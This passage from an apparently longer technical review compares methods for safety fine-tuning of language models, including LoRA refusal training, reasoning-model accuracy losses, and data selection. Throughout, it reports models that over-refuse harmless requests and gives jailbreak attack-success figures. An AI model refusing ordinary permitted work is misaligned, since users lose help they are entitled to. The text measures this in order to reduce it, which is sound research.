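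LoRA also has its own settings to search over. Mou and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 20 and found that high ranks weakened the safety gain slightly, while low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more. The best rank for the 14B model was 16. The multiplier may explain this better than the rank. With $\alpha$ fixed at 16, the multiplier falls from 4 at rank 4 to 0.8 at rank 20, so the low-rank add-ons had a stronger effect. Even with this search, training five add-ons on 4,000 examples each takes a quarter as many examples as training on the five mixes that Mou and colleagues compared.

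### Adding new attacks in rounds

An add-on is convenient when testers keep finding new attacks, because the developer can train it on the new refusals without rebalancing the mix of safety and general data. Mou and colleagues compared LoRA SFT with full-parameter DPO, both on safety data alone, in an experiment that introduced 15 kinds of jailbreak over three rounds.

| Model | Method | WildJailbreak: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MMLU after round 3 | MT-Bench after round 3 |
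|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA SFT | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 | 53.70 | 7.16 |
| | Full-parameter DPO | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 | 44.65 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA SFT | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 | 69.83 | 7.63 |
| | Full-parameter DPO | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 | 69.75 | 7.85 |

LoRA protected both models better and avoided the sharp drop in Llama's MMLU score. But the two methods train different weights and also use different losses: LoRA used SFT and the other method used DPO, which generally protects less well. On Qwen, where both methods preserved MMLU, LoRA's safety advantage could come entirely from SFT.

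Training in rounds also worked less well than training once. When a single run covered all 15 kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time on Llama and 7.80% on Qwen. After three rounds, the rates were about three times as high on Llama and twice as high on Qwen. A developer who has kept the earlier safety data would do better to discard the old add-on and train a new one on all the data, which takes little compute with only 4,000 examples.

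The losses might also build up over more rounds. Llama's MT-Bench score fell each round, from 7.43 to 7.39, 7.22 and 7.16. If a developer stacks a new rank-8 add-on in every round, the total change can reach rank 24 after three rounds and rank 80 after ten, so it gradually loses the low rank that was supposed to protect the model. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers would adapt to each new version.

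### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and safety training can severely damage this reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5. They used supervised fine-tuning to update all of the model's parameters on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, a set of harmful requests with short refusals. The average share of safe replies on three tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. The 32B version's average accuracy fell less, from 68.4% to 47.0%, on a slightly different set of tests.

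Some of this loss probably comes from refusals, as it did for chat models. Every DirectRefusal reply begins with the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!" A model trained on these replies can learn to refuse harmless questions or skip its reasoning. After the training, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, down from 100%.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025, revised January 2026), Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA avoids most of the safety tax. They fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate its R1 reasoning model. They used DirectRefusal with no general data, and the add-on usually had rank 1.

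The experiments measured safety on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two programming benchmarks. LoRA made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14B model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, but the 7B model improved.

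Xue and Mirzasoleiman's programming tests also suggest that the safety tax comes partly from models refusing requests. The standard test software writes the first words of each reply, which pushes the model to produce code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it stopped reasoning models from writing out their working. They note that it also hid the damage from full-parameter training, because models trained that way often refuse without it.

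They then looked for the smallest add-on that works:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off on the 14B model.
- **Type of layer.** Training only the MLP layers, which process each token's internal state separately, did about as well as training the attention layers too.
- **Matrix.** Each MLP layer has three matrices. Training only the up-projection, one of the two that expand the internal state, matched or beat training all three.
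- **Depth.** Training only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 did nearly as well as training every layer. Early or late layers alone did worse.

A rank-1 add-on to the up-projections in 16 layers of this model has about 303,000 trainable numbers, or 0.002% of the model's weights. But $\alpha$ was again 16 at every rank, so the rank-1 add-on also had the largest multiplier, and its stronger effect may partly explain why it worked well.

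A different kind of experiment supports the findings about layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe version of the same model. They tested two pairs of models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. In the first pair, copying the MLP weights restored 17 to 27 of 30 refusals, depending on the test, while copying the attention weights restored only 2 to 10. They also ran six searches for the most useful group of four MLP layers, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all of them, in models with 28 or 32 layers. These layers are somewhat earlier than the middle layers that worked best for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, but the ranges overlap as a share of depth.

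Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a version of each model after every pass through the data and compared the best version of each. A developer therefore still has to choose when to stop, although one run produces all ten versions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks as beyond the scope of safety training and did not test over-refusal. Their result applies to plainly harmful requests, which are easier to recognize than the jailbreaks Mou and colleagues used.

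### Does the update use separate directions?

Mou and colleagues explain their results by the directions in which LoRA changes the model. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$W_0 = U_0 S_0 V_0^{\top}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are perpendicular input directions. The singular values in $S_0$ give how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction, and the columns of $U_0$ give the outputs. The change from safety training, $\Delta W$, has its own input directions, $V_\Delta$. If

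$$V_\Delta^{\top}V_0 \approx 0$$

the two sets are nearly perpendicular, or orthogonal. Mou and colleagues argue that the safety update then leaves the model's existing abilities alone.

To measure this, they took the eight strongest directions of $W_0$ and of $\Delta W$ in every weight matrix, calculated all 64 dot products between the two sets, and used the largest as the similarity. Even in the most similar matrices, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full-parameter training.

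A similarity below 0.1 is not very remarkable, because random directions in a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Llama 3.1 8B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions, so the dot product of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The largest of 64 such products would be about 0.04, and the largest across all the model's matrices about 0.06. LoRA's update may therefore be hardly more separate from the original directions than a random update would be.

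Eight directions are also a small part of 4,096. A typical weight matrix responds to every direction to some degree, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them. Suppose a matrix has only two directions, and the analysis includes only the stronger:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 3\end{pmatrix}$$

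The update responds only to the second direction, so its similarity to the strongest direction of $W_0$ is zero. But it still changes the output from $(10, 3)$ to $(16, 3)$, because this input has a large component in the second direction. The damage depends on how much ordinary inputs overlap with the update, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

They also recorded the model's internal state at the last token for 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts. LoRA SFT changed most weights more than full-parameter training did, yet it moved the state less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. LoRA's changes therefore act more selectively, at least on ordinary harmless requests, and its effect doesn't come simply from changing the model less.

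Mou and colleagues also trained add-ons on finance and code data. Both reduced general ability more than the safety add-on did and had a higher similarity. But these add-ons also learned new ways of answering ordinary questions, which could have lowered the scores regardless of direction.

The most direct test of whether a more orthogonal update preserves more of a model's ability comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments on their 14B model. In most modules, LoRA's update overlapped less with the original weights than the full-parameter update did, but sometimes only slightly. They then removed the parts of the LoRA update along the 64 strongest input and output directions. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. The best version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA and did slightly better on one programming benchmark, but slightly worse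 on the other.

Orthogonality may therefore help a little, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason LoRA works. The loss of safety also suggests that some refusal behaviour depends on the model's strongest directions.

Better evidence supports the related idea that a low-rank change can provide most of what a model needs for refusing. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of safe models on 500 harmful answers. They reversed the resulting weight change to get a "safety vector", which they could add to a model that had become unsafe. They kept only the part of the vector that lay in a low-rank space, which they calculated from the safe model's activations on 128 harmful requests and refusals.

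After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. An older method that adds the whole safety vector raised the refusal rate to 51% but cut classification accuracy from 86% to 69%. Adding the low-rank part instead raised the refusal rate to 100%, with 85% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also gave more weight to the strongest directions, so the low rank may not explain all of the improvement. But the comparison suggests that much of the accuracy loss came from parts of the safety vector that weren't needed for refusals.

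### When excess rank does damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a different theory, about how many directions the update can use. They study a simple linear model that starts with a base task, representing reasoning, and then trains on a second task, representing safety. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions, and each has a little random noise in the other directions.

In this model, full-parameter training eventually erases the ability to do the base task completely. The base weights don't help with safety and turn the noise into small errors, so training removes those weights.

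LoRA can change the weights in at most $r$ directions. If safety needs $r_s$ of them, training uses those first and spends the surplus, $\Delta = r - r_s$, on removing the strongest base directions. When $r$ is at least $r_s$, the damage to the base task satisfies

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{\Delta}{d_{\text{base}}} + \text{a small term}$$

Here $C$ is the loss from forgetting the base task entirely, and $d_{\text{base}}$ is its intrinsic dimension. If the base weights have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, then

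$$d_{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

This is high when an ability is spread over many directions and low when it depends on a few.

Suppose the base weights have singular values 3, 2 and 1, and safety needs one direction. The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the base task's intrinsic dimension is $d_{\text{base}} = 14/9 \approx 1.56$. A rank-1 add-on uses its only direction for safety, so it does no damage to the base task. A rank-2 add-on also removes the strongest base direction, which causes $9/14$, or 64%, of the maximum loss. A rank-3 add-on causes 93%. If the base task instead had 100 equal singular values, its intrinsic dimension would be 100. A rank-2 add-on would cause 1% of the maximum loss, and a rank-8 add-on would cause 7%.

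If the rank $r$ is too low, the model can't learn the safety task well. The loss on safety is at least $C(1 - r/d_s)$ whenever $r$ is below $d_s$, the intrinsic dimension of the safety task. LoRA should therefore work best when the safety task is simple and the ability being preserved is complex. In simulations with a safety task of dimension 1.2, no rank worked when the base task had the same dimension. A narrow range of ranks worked when the base task had dimension 15.5, and a wide range worked when it had dimension 118.5.

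The theory explains why a rank-1 add-on could be enough, but nobody has measured the intrinsic dimension of reasoning or instruction following. In a real model, each ability is spread over many layers, so its intrinsic dimension can't be determined from any single matrix.

Another weakness of the explanation for full-parameter training is that forgetting in the linear model is very slow. Suppose the safety inputs have scale 1 in their own directions and noise of 0.1 elsewhere, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining safety error by 0.8 and the base weights by 0.998. After 20 steps, only 1% of the safety error remains, but the base weights are still at 96% of their original values. A developer could avoid nearly all the damage by stopping early, without using LoRA.

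Real reasoning models lose their ability sooner than this suggests. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of refusals from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Much of this damage probably comes from effects the linear model leaves out, such as refusals spreading from harmful questions to harmless ones that share the same features.

### Why the results conflict

The two LoRA papers report conflicting results for chat models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained the small chat model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and general ability. They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, so it tolerates less excess rank. But Mou and colleagues used much higher ranks on larger chat models, and Qwen2.5 7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, hardly changed. The type of ability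 therefore can't fully explain the poor trade-off in the small model.

Model size may be part of the explanation, since small models seem to have more trouble learning to refuse. When Lu and colleagues trained three models on the same mix, the two larger ones refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, while Qwen2.5 1.5B refused more than 75%. Yet Manacá, with 1.7 billion weights, learned to refuse with a rank-32 LoRA add-on. Menezes and colleagues report that its average classification score went from 45.0 to 45.1, although it got worse at following precise formatting instructions. Nearly half of its training mix was general data, so small models may need general data that larger ones can do without.

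The safety data also differed. GPT-4 wrote the replies that Mou and colleagues used, and the dataset's creators corrected the unsafe ones. DirectRefusal's replies all begin with the same thought, which may encourage a model to refuse indiscriminately. If Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal for the small model too, that could have hurt its scores on harmless questions.

The tests could also exaggerate the disagreement. The small model's general tests were COPA, MultiRC and CB, which require short answers to questions about causes, reading passages and whether one statement follows from another. A model that starts refusing or changes its answer format could do badly on these without losing much understanding. CB's standard validation set has only 56 questions, so one answer changes the score by 1.8 points.

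Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used a learning rate five times as high as Mou and colleagues did, and their usual rank-1 add-on had a multiplier eight times as large. A 1.5B model might tolerate training with lower values.

The closest replication from 2026 shows that training can also be too weak. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. Reasoning stayed intact, at 58.0%, but the model became no safer. The share of safe replies stayed at 38.3%, and the scores on all three jailbreak and harmful-request tests were identical to those before training. The add-on had probably learned very little. With the same settings, training on refusals that the model had first rephrased in its own words raised the share of safe replies to 98.7% and left reasoning at 59.2%. LoRA could therefore teach the model to refuse,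 but not from the original refusals at this training strength.

| Study | Model | Learning rate | Rank | Multiplier $\alpha/r$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Chat, 7B and 8B | 0.00001 | 8 | 2 | Much safer, small losses |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Reasoning, 7B to 14B | 0.00005 | 1 | 16 | Much safer, small losses |
| Xie and colleagues | Reasoning, 7B | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 | No safer, no losses |

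Three studies are too few to separate the effect of strength from the effects of data and model type. Training one small and one large chat model on both safety datasets, at the same two or three strengths, would show which factor matters most.

Other work supports the general idea of low-rank safety training. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) introduces SAILS, which chooses the space for a low-rank update in advance instead of letting training find it. With SAILS, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 99.2% of test requests and lost little general ability. Ordinary LoRA evidently doesn't always find the best low-rank update. On Gemma 2 9B, it had a harmfulness score of 1.54 on a set of unfamiliar requests, compared with 1.01 for SAILS, where 1 is the best possible score.

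### LoRA can still cause over-refusal

Mou and colleagues report no over-refusal rate for any of their LoRA models. They probably had suitable prompts for measuring it, because WildJailbreak's test set has 2,210 requests, including some harmless ones written to resemble jailbreaks. All their attack success rates on this set are multiples of 0.05%, which is consistent with 2,000 harmful requests and would leave 210 harmless ones. The stable MMLU and MT-Bench scores rule out frequent refusals of ordinary questions. But few of those questions sound dangerous, so a model could do well on both tests and still refuse harmless requests that do, such as how to kill a Python process.

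LoRA alone doesn't prevent needless refusals. Manacá's developers used it for every mix in their scan, and the rate of needless refusals still depended heavily on the share of general data.

Menezes and colleagues report that Manacá refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests before its safety stage, so the training had to teach it almost everything about when to refuse. Llama 3.1, by contrast, already resisted more than 80% of WildJailbreak attacks. An add-on for a model like Llama 3.1 may only need to extend a distinction the model already makes, so it would need less general data.

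But over-refusal can also appear in a model that already has safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes using a rank-32 LoRA add-on to teach Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful political requests. The basic recipe caused over-refusal, so the researchers added examples of helpful answers. Adding them means deciding how many to use, a decision that LoRA was supposed to make unnecessary.

Training only certain layers may not solve the problem either. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained reasoning model, into its less safe counterpart, the new model also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights caused no refusals of harmless prompts but restored far fewer refusals of harmful ones. The second pair of models showed no over-refusal, but it was tested on only five harmless prompts.

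A developer can adjust the strength of a finished add-on by changing its multiplier, much as they can adjust the blend in a merge. Each new setting must be tested but requires no further training. Lowering the multiplier would probably reduce needless refusals, but it would also weaken refusals of harmful requests. To reduce only the needless refusals, the developer would need examples that teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

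## Choosing safety data that does less damage

A LoRA add-on trained on refusals can still make a model refuse harmless requests. Some researchers argue that better training examples would reduce this damage and make the proportion of safety data matter less. They have tried covering more kinds of harm with fewer examples, adding harmless requests that look harmful, and replacing refusals with reasons. Developers could skip the search for the right proportion only if results stayed about the same across proportions, rather than just improving at one, and few experiments have tested this.

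### Where more safety data stops helping

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. They trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO on two of these mixes, and with a modified DPO on a smaller, more carefully composed one. The three safety columns give the percentage of safe answers. Bal-Safe contains 10,000 difficult requests from the company's search app.

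| Safety examples | Safety share | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 95.4 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
| 20,000, DPO | 7.1% | 97.2 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| 60,000, DPO | 18.8% | 99.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| 14,000 by type, modified DPO | 5.1% | 98.2 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 67.9 |

Tripling the ordinary safety data raised the Bal-Safe score by 6.6 points but lowered the general ability score by 7.5 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset made the model "over safe" without teaching it what makes a request dangerous. They didn't test over-refusal separately in this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from refusals rather than lost ability.

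One study divided harmful requests into those that involve dangerous facts but show no bad intent, those that show bad intent without any dangerous words, and those that combine the two. Adding training examples of bad intent had little effect beyond about 3,000. Safety on dangerous facts kept improving as the data grew, probably because the model often lacked the relevant knowledge. For example, acetaminophen is a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is heroin, and a model that doesn't know this can't tell which question to refuse. Letting the model look up information and check its own answer raised the share of safe answers to requests involving dangerous facts from 72.9% to 90.1%. A developer may therefore be using thousands of refusals to teach facts that the model could look up in a reference text.

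The 14,000-example set contains 10,000 examples of dangerous facts, 3,000 of bad intent and 1,000 of both. Training on it gave much better results on Bal-Safe than training on 60,000 ordinary examples, but the modified DPO, which ignores parts of an answer that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, may explain some of the gain. Tan and colleagues also found the three amounts by tuning, so their method has three proportions to tune instead of one.

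### Covering more kinds of harm

Li and colleagues built LIS, short for "Less is Safer", by choosing 1,200 harmful prompts that together cover as many kinds of risk as possible. To identify the risks, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic, such as biological weapons or pornography. Their autoencoder, made for Llama 3.1 8B, has about 130,000 features.

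A feature counts as active in a prompt if any token activates it. Let $p_j$ be the share of prompts in a dataset that activate feature $j$. Li and colleagues calculate its log-odds,

$$\text{logodds}(p_j) = \log\frac{p_j+\epsilon}{1-p_j+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. They do this for a safety dataset and for Alpaca, a general one, and subtract:

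$$\text{Score}(j) = \text{logodds}(p_j^{\text{safe}}) - \text{logodds}(p_j^{\text{gen}})$$

Features with a positive score count as safety-related. Because the score uses log-odds, a rare feature can score higher than a common one even when its frequency differs by fewer percentage points. A feature that appears in 0.1% of general prompts and 1% of safety prompts scores about 2.3, while one that appears in 50% of general prompts and 55% of safety prompts scores only 0.2.

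The selection then builds up the dataset one prompt at a time. At each step it adds the prompt

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features that no earlier choice has covered and $|x|$ is the number of words. Without the division, long prompts would nearly always win because they have more chances to activate a feature. One of the first choices was a 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud. A 212-word prompt about justifying violent protests came near the bottom of the ranking, since it repeats one theme and would have needed more than 12 times as many new features to compete.

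The 1,200 chosen prompts covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had separately labeled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random 1,200. In one test, Li and colleagues used several methods to choose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core and trained a Llama 3.1 model on each set. The model trained on examples chosen by their own method gave unsafe answers to 10.02% of SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, compared with 19.68% for the model trained on random examples. They don't report over-refusal rates for this test.

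Selecting for coverage showed little clear benefit in the main experiments, which used a learning rate ten times as high and drew on a related dataset, TRIDENT-Edge. A model trained on 2,400 selected safety examples gave unsafe answers 2.09% of the time and refused 56.48% of harmless test prompts, compared with 2.26% and 52.05% for a model trained on 2,400 random examples. Selection did not reduce needless refusals here, and it may matter mostly when training is light or examples are very few.

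### Harmless requests that look harmful

The other half of LIS consists of 1,200 harmless prompts written to provoke refusals. Lu and colleagues call adding such examples the most straightforward remedy for over-refusal. Li and colleagues produced theirs with a loop of models:

1. A generator takes a mildly sensitive prompt from OR-Bench and rewrites it to sound more dangerous.
2. A safety classifier checks it. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the generator tries again.
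3. If the classifier objects, a judge decides whether the prompt is really harmful. If it is, the generator revises it using the judge's explanation.
4. Once a prompt alarms the classifier but passes the judge, another model writes a reply that helps with the harmless part and avoids or warns about the rest.

One prompt began as a request for help with a strongly worded message to a public figure. The first rewrite was a request for ways to track an official's private schedule, which the judge rejected as stalking. The judge accepted the next version, a request for ways to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval. A professional annotator later checked 200 of the finished prompts and approved 91%.

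The table gives average rates, and the F1 score that combines them, for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to follow instructions but not for safety.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.38% | 27.73% | 82.32 |
| LIS method, safety data only | 2,400 | 2.09% | 56.48% | 60.26 |
| LIS method, borderline data only | 2,400 | 27.40% | 18.11% | 76.96 |
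| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.74% | 36.83% | 71.46 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.75% | 28.52% | 79.38 |

The LIS model was safer than the one trained on the full WildJailbreak dataset on all six safety measures, with less than 1% as many examples. Their average over-refusal rates are nearly equal, but the results differ widely by test. The LIS model refused 34.80% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, compared with 6.40% for the WildJailbreak model. On *FalseReject*, the LIS model refused 10.53% and the WildJailbreak model 48.69%. Li and colleagues modeled their loop on the one that produced *FalseReject*, so LIS had an advantage on that test. If *FalseReject* were excluded, WildJailbreak would have the higher F1 on Llama, by 82.4 to 79.5.

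The evidence for LIS is stronger on Qwen3.5 9B, where it beat WildJailbreak by 87.09 to 79.67 and would still lead by 86.1 to 83.8 without *FalseReject*. This also shows that a dataset chosen using Llama's features can suit another model. However, Li and colleagues tuned the training settings for a dataset the size of LIS and left out the general data that WildJailbreak's own recipe includes, so WildJailbreak could probably do better.

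The borderline examples also changed how the model handled jailbreaks. About 65% of the borderline replies end with "I hope this helps" or something similar. The LIS model ended 20% of its safe answers to one set of jailbreaks this way, while models trained only on safety data never did. The LIS model had apparently learned to look for a harmless part of each request and help with that. But it also gave unsafe answers to those jailbreaks more often (12.54%) than a model trained only on random safety data (8.14%).

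Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, isolated the effect of borderline data more cleanly. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak 64 times, and three safety classifiers voted on every answer. A prompt's hardness is

$$\text{hr}(p) = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers to } p}{64}$$

The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts, and it always gave a harmful answer to 5. Its answers to the other 2,388 were sometimes harmful and sometimes safe, so the developer can correct the weakness by training the model on its own safe answers. Gupta and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on on the hardest half of these prompts, then repeated the training with one harmless prompt for every jailbreak. The harmless prompts used the same disguises as the jailbreaks, such as role-play, and the model's own helpful answers served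 as their training targets. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Safety share | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: WildGuardMix | Refused: disguised harmless prompts (WildJailbreak) | Refused: disguised harmless prompts (WildGuardMix) | Refused: ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
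| Hardest jailbreaks | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Hardest jailbreaks + harmless | 50% | 5.1 | 2.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random jailbreaks | 100% | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Random jailbreaks + harmless | 50% | 7.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

The second row counts against Mou and colleagues' idea of training LoRA on safety data alone. The add-on made the model refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and nearly a third of ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Mou and colleagues, so the model might refuse less if the add-on were trained at a lower rate.

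Adding harmless prompts reversed much of this damage but raised attack success. With the hardest jailbreaks in the training data, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.1%, still less than half the original rate. With random jailbreaks in the training data, WildGuardMix attacks succeeded more often than before any training. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern but kept more of the over-refusal. Even with the harmless prompts added, it refused 52% to 72% of disguised harmless requests.

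Choosing harder jailbreaks had much the same effect as raising the safety share. When safety data made up half the mix, the hardest examples protected the model better than random ones but also caused more needless refusals. A developer who copies the 1:1 mix but not the selection rule could get a very different model. Gupta and colleagues tested only this ratio, and they did not compare their disguised harmless prompts with the same number of ordinary ones.

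Fewer harmless examples can be enough when each one closely matches a harmful example. *Safety for Whom?* rewrote harmful political requests to keep the topic but make the intent harmless, and added about 5,000 of these rewritten requests to training data that contained about 32,400 refusals. On new prompt pairs, Qwen3 8B then refused 4.16% of the harmless requests instead of 32.94%, while its refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Xue and colleagues' small set of closely matched examples worked in the same way.

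The answers matter as well as the prompts. Another experiment in *Safety for Whom?* replaced about 5,000 answers from an outside dataset with Qwen's own answers to nearly the same prompts. Over-refusal on *XSTest* fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. The proportion of safety data hardly changed, so a developer who varied only that proportion could have missed this improvement.

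### Reasons in place of refusals

Most refusals begin with almost the same words, so a model can lower its training loss by learning when to say "I'm sorry". An alarming word in the request is an easy cue. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested training replies that leave out the apology and give only the reason for refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, a Llama model trained on these replies said that doing so was illegal and dangerous. It did explain how to blow up a balloon, whereas the model trained on full refusals declined to.

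Kim and Kim began with 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, so 20% of the examples were safety data. A separate language model edited the safety replies into three versions: only the refusal, only the reason, or both. Kim and Kim then fine-tuned four pretrained models on each version. The table gives the results for replies with both parts, then for reasons alone. Partial refusals count as refusals.

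| Model | Harmless *XSTest* prompts refused | Harmless OKTest prompts refused | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 29% | 59% → 40% | 2% → 2% | 2% → 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% → 25% | 45% → 23% | 1% → 4% | 0% → 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% → 32% | 49% → 31% | 1% → 0% | 3% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% → 35% | 45% → 24% | 2% → 3% | 2% → 3% |

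Needless refusals fell sharply in all four models. Safety fell slightly on MaliciousInstruct, where Mistral answered 6% of harmful requests instead of none. When GPT-5.1 judged the same kind of test, the two versions differed by at most three points and neither was consistently safer. On four test sets that include jailbreaks, they were about equally safe.

Reasons that name the requested action worked even better. With "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal", Llama refused only 20% of the *XSTest* prompts, close to the 15% for Meta's own chat version of the model. But the more specific reasons led Mistral to answer 8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests.

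The fixed opening seems to be a large part of the problem, whatever its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama's refusals on *XSTest* rose from 29% to 56%. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of the original ones lowered the rate from 61% to 45%, still well above the 29% for reasons alone. Reasons cut to one sentence were about as short as bare refusals but caused far fewer needless refusals, so the length of the replies doesn't explain the gap either.

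Kim and Kim also increased the number of safety examples while keeping the same recipe. This experiment comes closest to testing whether better replies make the proportion of safety data matter less. The last six columns give the percentage of harmless *XSTest* prompts each model refused.

| Safety examples | Safety share | Llama: refusal only | Llama: both | Llama: reason only | Qwen: refusal only | Qwen: both | Qwen: reason only |
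|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 52 | 61 | 29 | 69 | 63 | 35 |
| 512 | 33% | 68 | 63 | 25 | 72 | 61 | 34 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 76 | 64 | 29 | 76 | 64 | 45 |
| 2,048 | 67% | 84 | 65 | 30 | 80 | 66 | 46 |

With bare refusals, Llama's over-refusal rose from 52% to 84% as the safety share increased. With reasons alone, it stayed close to 30%, while the share of MaliciousInstruct requests that the model answered fell from 6% to zero. A developer using reasons with this model could therefore add safety data with little effect on over-refusal. Qwen's over-refusal was less steady with reasons alone, rising 11 points. Replies that combined a refusal with reasons also gave nearly constant rates, but at about twice the level seen with reasons alone, so a steady rate isn't necessarily a good one.

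Safety could also vary with the content of the replies. After training on 512 examples with replies that gave only reasons, Mistral answered 12% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and Gemma 11%, compared with 3% and 6% when the replies had both parts. With 2,048 reasons-only examples, both models answered 4%. Kim and Kim tested general ability only for the smallest safety dataset, where the three versions scored about the same on average, so the effect of a 67% safety share on mathematics or knowledge is unknown.

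### The choices that remain

Finding good examples can take as much work as comparing mixes, depending on the method. Scoring a prompt for LIS takes about 11 milliseconds on one GPU, so a developer can rank all 19,000 prompts in TRIDENT-Edge in under four minutes. But measuring hardness as Gupta and colleagues did takes 320,000 answers, roughly as many as testing all of Mou and colleagues' mixes, plus 960,000 judgments. The hardness scores apply only to the model that gave the answers, so a developer has to repeat the work for each new model.

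Developers still need general data when they use better safety examples. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on LIS, its score fell from 68.43 to 66.88 on MMLU, from 85.67 to 83.84 on GSM8K and from 57.32 to 55.22 on a set of competition problems. Training on the 19,000 examples in TRIDENT-Edge caused only slightly larger losses. Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the data composition to their needs, which means choosing how much general data to add.

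Borderline data also adds a third source to the mix, which makes a full search larger. The amounts of each source can't safely be tuned one at a time, because the kinds of harmless data interact. In *Safety for Whom?*, adding general answers to a mix that already contained dangerous-sounding harmless prompts reduced over-refusal further but increased unsafe answers.

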